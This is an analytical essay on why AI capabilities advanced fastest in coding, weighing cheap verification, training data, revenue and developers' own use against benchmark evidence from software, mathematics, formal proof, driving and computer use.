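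A defender of the own-use explanation can reply that internal tasks are messier than those in METR's suite and require more background knowledge. One employee interviewed at Anthropic called Claude's lack of this knowledge the "cold start problem" and said it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. The employee knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude didn't, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job. The reply is a good one because models might do even worse on equally messy tasks at a bank or a hospital, so the gap between internal tasks and METR's suite doesn't show whether own use has helped.

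Differences within the companies' own work are more informative. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A computer can score this work by timing the program and checking its output. Claude is much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, although Anthropic's researchers do that all the time too. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents do, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention over a recent six-month period.

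This pattern fits cheap verification better than own use. Greenblatt points out that most AI research requires either expensive experiments or good judgment, so relatively little of it is easy to check. Some evidence points the other way. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

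The two explanations also overlap because staff prefer to give AI work they can check. In August 2025, more than half of the 132 employees in Anthropic's survey said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. In interviews, employees said they handed over tasks that were easy to verify and kept those that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. The feedback developers get from colleagues is therefore mostly about the kind of work that automatic tests already cover.

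### How to test the own-use explanation

A fair test would compare models' progress on the languages, tools and machine-learning code that AI companies use with their progress on other software that is just as easy to check, just as valuable to customers and just as common in public code. If developers' own use matters, models should improve faster on the first group. Anthropic's speed test can't settle this because it covers only one kind of program, and that kind is very easy to check.

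Comparing two companies would help to rule out other causes. Suppose company A's staff write mostly in one language, X, while company B's staff use X and Y equally. Over a year, the models improve by these amounts on tests of equal difficulty:

| | Gain in language X | Gain in language Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's models | 20 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| Company B's models | 15 points | 12 points | 3 points |

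Company B's models also improved more in X, perhaps because X has more public code or more customers. Subtracting B's difference from A's leaves 5 points that Company A's own use might explain. The comparison would still be misleading if A's customers also preferred X, so researchers would need to check what each company's customers use.

AI has also progressed rapidly in mathematics, even though AI companies don't depend on contest problems or formal proofs the way they depend on software, so rapid progress doesn't require developers' daily use. But many AI researchers know enough mathematics to write problems and judge answers, so their expertise may still have helped.

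If developers' own use explains the lead, tools that AI companies rely on every day should improve early, even if few other people pay for them. Automated code review is a good candidate. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. When the reviewer misses a bug, the engineers who deal with the consequences work alongside the people who can improve the reviewer. A tool for writing fire-safety plans would not get this help, even if building owners were willing to pay a lot for it.

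## Whether easily checked software tasks advance faster than other software tasks

Fire-safety plans differ from code in all four of the ways that might explain AI's lead in coding, so if AI is worse at writing them, any of the four could be the reason. Two software tasks usually have more in common. The same customers pay for both, models learned about both from the same public repositories, and engineers at AI companies do both. But some software tasks, such as fixing a bug, are far easier to check than others, such as redesigning a large program. If ease of checking matters a lot, AI should be much better at the easily checked ones.

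Tasks that are easy to check also tend to have clear instructions and to split easily into small steps. Either trait could help a model even if easy checking did not, which weakens the comparison.

### A twentyfold gap

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that models' 50% time horizon on some software tasks was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. These tasks, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had previously expected a ratio of about 4, and now thought one well above 100 was plausible.

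A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings. Greenblatt says horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, so at that pace the easily checked tasks were about 15 months ahead of METR's. A factor of 4 would have put them only 7 months ahead.

In absolute terms, Greenblatt thought the horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years of human work. At the start of 2026, METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee. Twenty times that is 100 hours, or two and a half work weeks. For twenty times the horizon on METR's suite to reach a month, that horizon would have to be more than eight hours. That is possible, since Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Opus 4.6, and the tasks in METR's suite were too short to measure its horizon accurately, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points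 out.

METR's tasks are software tasks too, and a program can score most of them. But on Greenblatt's tasks, the agent can also check its own work as it goes, for days if needed, so a bad early decision does little lasting harm. Greenblatt says he had not properly accounted for how this helps agents during the task, in addition to the help that checking gives in training. He sees a much bigger gap between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only its developers can check than between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, AI's lead in coding owes more to agents' ability to keep testing and repairing their work than to reinforcement learning.

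Greenblatt also expects horizons on these tasks to grow ever faster, because an agent that notices and fixes all its mistakes could finish a project of any length. He thinks judgment and taste, meaning the ability to make good decisions when the answer isn't obvious, are improving much more slowly. He suspects taste comes mainly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the specific field, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Poor taste lowers code quality even when the instructions are precise.

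### What the estimate is based on

Greenblatt relied partly on his own trials. He built a system that divides work among many AI agents and gave it two software projects, each of which he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, then left the agents mostly alone, and they did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, lacked some features and was poorly coded.

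This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. Greenblatt chose the projects, did not identify them, and judged the results himself. Even for public examples, people disagree about how much human work an AI has replaced. One of Greenblatt's public examples is a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, which Claude wrote almost on its own. Greenblatt estimates that it replaced roughly a year of one person's work. In the online discussion of the Redwood Research post, a critic agreed only that it replaced more than a month, and complained that it was over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary compiler. Greenblatt replied that this was unsurprising, because the compiler doesn't optimize programs for speed.

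Another of Greenblatt's trials shows that easy checking isn't enough. He gave the same system an AI research task that was also easy to check, to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress. They mostly struggled to find good ideas and to decide which deserved more time.

Ideas may have become less of an obstacle since then. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from December. Its designers removed the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers and gave agents five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code in 28 cases. The agents had no internet access, but the papers were public, so the models may have learned some of the ideas in pretraining.

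### How the prediction for 2026 has fared

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days.

The closest test is a benchmark that METR and Epoch AI built, described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. An agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, though it can read the documentation and run the original as often as it likes. To succeed, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can use some of these tests while it works, but Epoch AI says it never sees about a third of them.

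Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Progress was fast. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark, according to its developers, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI thinks those would take a person months, so in mid-2026 AI still seemed some way from completing tasks that would take a person years.

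MirrorCode also doesn't control for public data. Its programs are mostly open source, and models have probably seen their code in pretraining. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains the results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. But it can't rule out that memorization helped.

A harder benchmark of the same kind, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks that include rebuilding the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, which people have developed for more than two decades. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports these results:

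| Model tested | All tests passed | More than 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | 0% of tasks | 3% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 18.5% of tasks | 70.5% of tasks |

Whether Greenblatt was right depends partly on what counts as finishing a program. A database that passes 96% of its tests might only word some error messages differently, or it might lose data. The best model has well under a 50% chance of passing every test on these tasks. Greenblatt's prediction looks much better if nearly complete programs count, as they did in his own trials.

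METR's newer horizon of about a week allows another rough check of Greenblatt's prediction. If the horizon for easily checked tasks were still 20 times as long, it would be about 20 weeks. A two-year horizon would require a ratio of about 100, which Greenblatt had called plausible but nobody has measured. On the evidence up to early December, his prediction was probably too optimistic, though not absurdly so.

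### Could a large team of newcomers do the same?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that these tasks are less impressive than they look because they are easy to split up. To rebuild a program that has 2,000 tests, an engineer can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing code, and run all the tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone new to the project could do this and then leave the next test to somebody else, so a long series of newcomers might finish a project that would take one expert months.

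The commenter proposed measuring a task by how long each of these newcomers would have to stay. Suppose a project takes one engineer 1,000 hours, but people working on it one after another, for 40 hours each, could also finish it. METR would count this as a 1,000-hour task, while the commenter would count it as a 40-hour task. The commenter thought the horizon on the tasks Greenblatt described might be only a few days or a week by this measure.

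The way AI fails supports this objection. A crowd of newcomers would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and leave code that was hard to maintain, and the commenter saw much the same faults in programs that AI had rebuilt. Searching for security holes also suits a crowd, because different people can look in different places. The commenter concluded that the longest horizons were mainly due to how easily the tasks could be split, not to reinforcement learning on such tasks.

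Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said that his own system mostly works by splitting tasks up. But he limited the newcomers' total hours to about 100 times what the project would normally take, because unlimited labour would make the measure meaningless. For the 1,000-hour project, that allows 2,500 people to work 40 hours each. He also argued that a short horizon on this measure could have large effects, since AI companies can run many agents at once. Agents may also suit this way of working better than people do, because they very quickly absorb the state of a project if someone has written it down.

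Verification is still part of the explanation despite this objection, because splitting a project this way depends on good tests. Without them, a newcomer couldn't tell whether a repair had broken somebody else's work. But some software is hard to build in small steps even with good tests. Greenblatt's examples are programs that depend on clever algorithms and systems in which many parts run at once. Conversely, writing explanations for 500 functions is easy to split up but hard to check automatically. Comparing AI's progress on these two kinds of work would help separate the effects of easy checking and easy splitting, but Greenblatt's trials did not include this comparison.

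Another commenter noticed something odd in the prediction about reliability. If a long task is a series of small steps, each with the same small chance of failure, the two horizons should have a fixed ratio:

50% horizon / 90% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

A model with a 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, should then have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. Greenblatt instead predicted a 90% horizon of hours or days. The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs an idea or good taste and that the model can't get past by trying again. Greenblatt agreed. So even on tasks he had selected for being easy to check, AI often fails because it lacks judgment, and the length of the project matters less.

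### When maintainers judge the same code

Another way to study verification is to have both automated tests and people judge the same code. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (August 2025) reports such a comparison on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and considered none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, and none of the four included adequate tests of its own.

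In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software and tests check the results. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes by five models and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

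Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automatic scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected.

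Some of this gap was inevitable. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, so the unadjusted approval rate could not exceed the automatic score. The assumption seems fair, since it was wrong for only one of 27 problems in a small check. But adding a second requirement can only lower a score, whatever the kind of work. The human changes give a better comparison, because they had also passed the tests and maintainers approved them more often.

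The reviewers rejected some changes for bad style and some for failing to fix the problem or breaking other parts of the program, which better tests might have caught. The gap therefore reflects both incomplete tests and qualities that are hard to test at all.

METR also compared rates of improvement, which bear more directly on whether checkable work is advancing faster. The answer depends heavily on which data are included:

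| Data | How much faster the automatic score rose than the approval rate, in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |

METR calls the overall result weak evidence that approvals are improving more slowly than test scores. For scikit-learn, approvals rose faster than test scores, although the uncertainty is large.

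Some of the study's limits may also make AI look worse than it is in practice. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the typical human change was only about 17 lines long. But METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

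### When the instructions are vague

People who ask a colleague to fix a bug assume, usually without saying so, that the colleague will follow the project's conventions and look for the same bug elsewhere. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents meet such unstated expectations. Open-source maintainers wrote loosely worded requests and detailed criteria for judging the results. One criterion might require an agent to fix a second copy of a bug when the request mentions only the first. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in how people measure them.

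Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rewriting a working program in another language, so the original shows exactly what the new one has to do. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored about 68% in October. On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the drop from one to the other isn't very informative. But two models equally good at a precisely specified task can evidently differ a lot when they have to work out what the user wants.

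These tasks are hard for the agent to check but not for the benchmark's designers, who have written down what the request leaves out. Cognition says maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At $100 an hour, that would be more than $4,000 per task, which an AI company could afford for thousands of training tasks. Training on them might teach models what maintainers usually expect, but an agent working on a new request still wouldn't have a list of the unstated requirements.

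### Tasks that only seem impossible to check

A task can also look impossible to check because every attempt at it is bad. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce part of a 2018 study on AI safety. In that study, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, and one of them has to argue for a wrong digit. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which decides after seeing only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

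Models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded only as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. Later, o3 got most of it right but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the lying program help its opponent. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

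The researcher argues that in 2023 this task would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because the attempts were too poor for a checker to distinguish better ones from worse ones. The same may be true of some research tasks today. Similarly, in METR's merge study, the approval rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

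Still, the 14 requirements could have been written in 2023, since the study was already public. The early models didn't succeed often enough to learn, which was also Qwen's problem with Fortran. A checklist is also much easier to write for a known experiment than for a new one, where nobody yet knows what a good result looks like. Partial credit doesn't always make a difference. When METR repeated its analysis counting any change that maintainers considered more than 80% finished, it found almost the same gap.

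### How much of the gap comes from verification

The decomposition objection can be roughly quantified. If each newcomer would need to stay for three days to a week, the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks is about 24 to 40 hours. The horizon on METR's suite was perhaps 5 to 8.5 hours at the time, so the gap shrinks from 20 times to between 3 and 8 times. Measured in doublings, the ease of splitting tasks into parts would account for a third to two-thirds of the original gap.

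Verification can't explain all of the rest of the difference, because Greenblatt's tasks also have unusually clear goals. An agent rebuilding gotree can run the original to settle any question about what its program should do, while an agent redesigning a program for a customer has no such reference. The benchmarks don't show how much the lack of a reference shortens the horizon. With an allowance for it, easy verification would make the horizon at most a few times longer, apart from its role in making the work easy to split. That is still a large effect, equal to several months of progress at recent rates.

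The evidence that easily checked work is also improving faster is much weaker. Greenblatt's view that taste lags behind comes from his own experience, and METR's trend depends on which models and projects it includes. In its 2025 study, METR thought documentation and code quality might be behind basic correctness but improving about as fast, and its later results are compatible with that.

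## Fields where cheap verification, data and demand come apart

Nearly all software tasks have paying customers and plenty of public code, so comparing them reveals little about how much demand and data matter. Other fields have only some of coding's advantages. Formal proof, for example, has an exact verifier but hardly any customers, while driving has enormous demand but no quick way to test for serious failures.

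The table shows how six fields rated on the four explanations before AI companies put much effort into building tests and training tasks for those fields.

| Field | Cheap verification | Data | Revenue | Own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Strong: tests run in seconds | Strong: public code comes with its history | Strong: coding tools earn billions of dollars a year | Strong: AI companies' staff write code every day |
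| Mathematics | Strong for final answers, weaker for written proofs | Strong: textbooks, papers and contest solutions are public | Weak: few people pay for proofs | Medium: many AI researchers know mathematics, but few need new theorems |
| Formal proof | Strong: a program checks every step | Weak: people have written little of it | Weak: few customers need it | Weak: most staff never use it |
| Computer use | Medium: a script can check the result, but usually only in a copy of the application | Weak: few people record how they work | Strong: most office work happens on a screen | Medium: staff use office software but do their main work in code |
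| Driving | Weak: serious failures are rare and dangerous | Strong: cars record vast amounts, though companies keep it private | Strong: people pay for rides | Weak: AI developers don't need it for their work |
| Customer service | Weak: a program can check a refund, but not whether the customer got good help | Medium: companies hold huge numbers of transcripts, mostly private | Strong: companies employ millions of people to do it | Weak: AI researchers rarely answer customers |

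Six fields are far too few to turn these ratings into numbers and calculate how much each explanation contributes. An equation with a weight for each of the four explanations and a constant has five unknowns, which leaves almost nothing to test it against. With a sixth unknown, such as a weight for how reliable a system must be before anyone can use it, the equation would generally fit all six fields perfectly even if the ratings were random. The ratings are also rough judgments, and the fields are included because they make good contrasts. Progress in one field can also cause progress in another, because the same few models now do most of this work. A single field can still count against an explanation if AI did well there without something the explanation treats as essential.

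### Mathematics

At the start of 2025, contest problems were still a serious test of AI's mathematical ability. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also helped improve a famous result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

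On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

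Revenue doesn't easily explain results like these, because mathematics brings in little money. Cheap verification explains them better. Mathematics problems with known answers are even easier to train on than code, because most don't need a simulated environment, as Barber and Denain point out. But a written proof can't be checked against an answer key. People graded the Olympiad solutions by hand, so part of AI's skill at proofs must have come from practice on other problems, from model graders or from formal proof.

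Someone who favours the revenue explanation could reply that prestige motivated companies to work on mathematics, much as revenue would have. OpenAI put two results about prime numbers in the announcement of a commercial product, presumably because it thought they would impress customers, investors and future employees. Prestige probably does explain why companies choose famous problems over equally difficult obscure ones, but it doesn't explain why they succeeded. Curing Alzheimer's disease would bring a company more prestige than solving the Riemann hypothesis, and far more money, but no AI company has produced a cure.

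Researchers' own interest is another possible cause, and a weaker version of the own-use explanation. Many people at AI companies studied mathematics, and Alpöge knew enough to steer the work. Interest and expertise may have made AI progress in mathematics come months or years earlier, but they help much less in a field like biology, where progress has to wait for experiments.

The most serious competing explanation is that AI's progress in mathematics came from skills learned in coding. Keeping track of 17 million lines of Lean is a software project, and a model that had practised on large codebases would have a big advantage. If those skills account for most of the progress, coding customers indirectly funded it, and mathematics is no longer evidence against the revenue explanation.

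That can't be the whole explanation, because companies trained models directly on mathematics from the start. OpenAI trained o1, which began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and coding problems together. Even if coding revenue paid for everything, the same spending improved mathematics much more than work such as designing research projects, which also requires long chains of reasoning. Something other than revenue must explain that difference, and the obvious candidates are verification and data. Mathematics can't be used to separate their effects, because it has plenty of both.

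### Formal proof

In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel rejects any proof that skips a case, and it doesn't need to judge whether the argument is convincing. This makes it about as good as a verifier can be, and better than software tests, which can miss errors.

AI had little Lean code to learn from. Mathlib, Lean's main library, had about two million lines in 2025, which volunteers had written over several years. If the amount of human-written data in a field were decisive, AI should have been poor at Lean for a long time.

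Instead, developers used the kernel to make more data. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin et al., 2024) started with about 870,000 contest-style problems in ordinary language. A model translated them into Lean statements and tried to prove them, and the kernel checked each attempt. The researchers trained the model on the proofs that passed and had it try again, eventually producing 8 million formal statements with proofs. The small model then proved 46.3% of the problems in a standard test within 64 attempts, twice as many as GPT-4.

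Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this on a larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof first learned from a large body of public code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. A translation model turned roughly one million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements for it to practise on. People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. It took up to three days per problem, while the students had four and a half hours for each set of three.

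Most of the 80 million statements produced from one million problems can't be faithful translations. The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a given statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose the problem asks for a proof that every even number above 2 has some property, and the translation leaves out "above 2". The new statement may be false. This matters little for practice, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could earn a reward for showing that the faulty statement fails for 2. Trying both directions also makes it more likely that a weak model succeeds at something and can start learning. Bad translations do much more damage when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

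Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude has since formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, taking 30 hours during testing. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had begun formalizing the theorem in 2024 with five years of funding. Thirty hours is extraordinarily fast, even though Claude may have benefited from the group's public work.

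Of the six fields, formal proof is the strongest evidence against the idea that a field needs a large stock of its own human-written data. It is also evidence against the explanations based on revenue and developers' own use, with the same caveat about spillover as for mathematics. But the data explanation still holds in a broader form, because both systems started with models trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics and code, and both needed hundreds of thousands of human-written problems. As with Fortran and the other rare programming languages, the verifier replaced data about how to write in the language more than data about how to think about the problems.

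An exact verifier can also fail to check things that people care about. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared five days after the 17-million-line one. The kernel accepted both, but mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, so they presumably didn't find the two equally satisfying.

### Driving

Driving is nearly the opposite of formal proof. Companies have spent many billions of dollars on automating it, and car cameras have recorded more driving than any person could watch. Yet AI improved more slowly at driving than in any other field in METR's 2025 comparison.

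The difficulty of checking is easy to quantify. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far a self-driving car would have to go without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If F is the human rate of fatal crashes per mile and C is the confidence required, the distance is:

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers change the software. Checking also takes more driving as the system improves. In a week, engineers can learn a lot from a car that makes a serious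 mistake every 100 miles, but almost nothing from one that makes a serious mistake every million miles.

Driverless services are nonetheless well past the experimental stage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It also expanded its coverage that month in areas including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

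Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. If the average ride is four miles, which is a guess, they drive about 12 million miles a month in California. At that rate, even this fleet would need about two years to complete Kalra and Paddock's test.

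The number of rides measures adoption. To measure performance, researchers compare crash rates, and they get answers sooner by counting injuries as well as deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo employees, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers on the same roads. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so after 56.7 million miles it was clear that the cars were safer by this measure, but not by how much.

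#### What simulation changed

A simulator lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation without hurting anyone. In a 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of the people involved. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can rerun these crashes on every new version of the software, much like software tests.

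Simulation can also supply practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program entirely in simulation, where copies of it drove among one another for 1.6 billion kilometres. One machine could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. The training used no human driving data, yet the program beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recorded traffic. The method resembles AlphaProof's, except that the program's errors show up as simulated collisions instead of rejected proofs.

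But the simulator gave the program the position of every car and pedestrian. A real car has to infer those positions from cameras and other sensors, in rain and low sun. The simulated people also have to behave like real ones. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real drivers, a program that cuts in too sharply will pass. Engineers can measure this kind of error only by driving on real roads, so simulation makes checking easier but doesn't eliminate slow road tests.

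Driving is hard to explain if demand and data are enough, and it fits the verification explanation fairly well. Another possible explanation is that driving requires much greater reliability. A coding agent that fails one time in five is still useful because the programmer can discard the bad attempt, but nobody can undo a crash, so even one failure in five thousand trips is too many for a car. AI may have learned to drive about as quickly as it learned to program, then spent a decade eliminating the last fraction of a percent of failures, which coding agents have never had to do. The 2025 figures can't rule this out, since they cover only one company's software and measure how far it drives between failures.

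### Computer use

Computer use is the best case of the six for studying what happens when people build the missing verifiers, because the work started recently and has clear before-and-after scores. There was always demand for it, because clerks, accountants and grants managers spend their days moving information between programs, many of which can be operated only through the screen. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made computer use a main selling point of the model.

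It lacked recordings of people doing this work. Companies rarely share real workflows because they contain private data and depend on in-house software. Public material is mostly beginners' tutorials, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. A clerk who corrects an invoice leaves no record of the changes like the one a code repository keeps.

The usual measure of progress is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Scripts check the final state of the computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model 12.2%. The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. They cover only models that worked solely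 through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

XLANG Lab repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. We can convert the other rows into time horizons with METR's formula if we treat every task as taking two minutes and assume the software value of β. On those assumptions, the horizon rose from about a minute and a half in July 2025 to about 16 minutes in August 2026. It doubled about every three and a half months, very close to the rate for software.

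#### How developers built the missing tasks

The rise coincided with AI companies buying many copies of websites and office programs for training agents. In these copies, a script can check whether an agent has, for example, updated a customer's address. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one. But a researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that everyone has AI throw together buggy websites, which are useless for training.

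Researchers also automated task writing. In *EvoCUA* (2026), a model writes each task together with a program that checks whether an agent has completed it, then runs both to make sure they work. *SCALECUA* (2026) names the shortage of checkable tasks as one of two main obstacles. It used more than 100 agents at a time to produce over 24,000 such tasks, but only about 3,000 were good enough for reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 68.7% on OSWorld, well above the best commercial model of a year earlier.

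*CUA-Gym* (2026) argues that the shortage was worse for computer use than for software engineering. In two coding projects, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, each doubling of the number of training tasks raised scores by about the same number of points, and this still held at tens of thousands of tasks. Nobody had shown a comparable trend for computer use, because nobody had enough tasks to test for one.

The timing fits the idea that computer use improved because developers built environments, but it doesn't prove it. Models were improving in general during this period, including at the accurate clicking that early agents had lacked. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a crowded screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

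#### Whether it caught up

Models now do better than people on the old OSWorld tasks, which take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim through an outdated web portal. To do this, it must read the right amount from messy receipts, match the orders against emails and a bank account, find an employee detail in an old report, and notice a new email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.5% on the short ones.

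Scores then rose quickly. By early December *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%. It also lists a score of 31.4% for another run of the same model at the same effort setting, so the set-up matters a great deal. The same crude conversion gives a horizon of about 75 minutes for the higher score and 40 minutes for the lower. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 when OpenAI compared their partial scores on a subset of the tasks, so its horizon is probably similar.

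METR's software horizon for models like GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, or a work week, which is 30 to 60 times as long as these estimates for computer use. In 2025 the gap was about fifty-fold. Computer use improved enormously but did not catch up, because software was improving just as fast. The comparison is shaky, and *OSWorld 2.0* is strict, since an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task and tasks have 27 on average. But a gap that had shrunk to two or three times would probably be visible even in numbers this rough.

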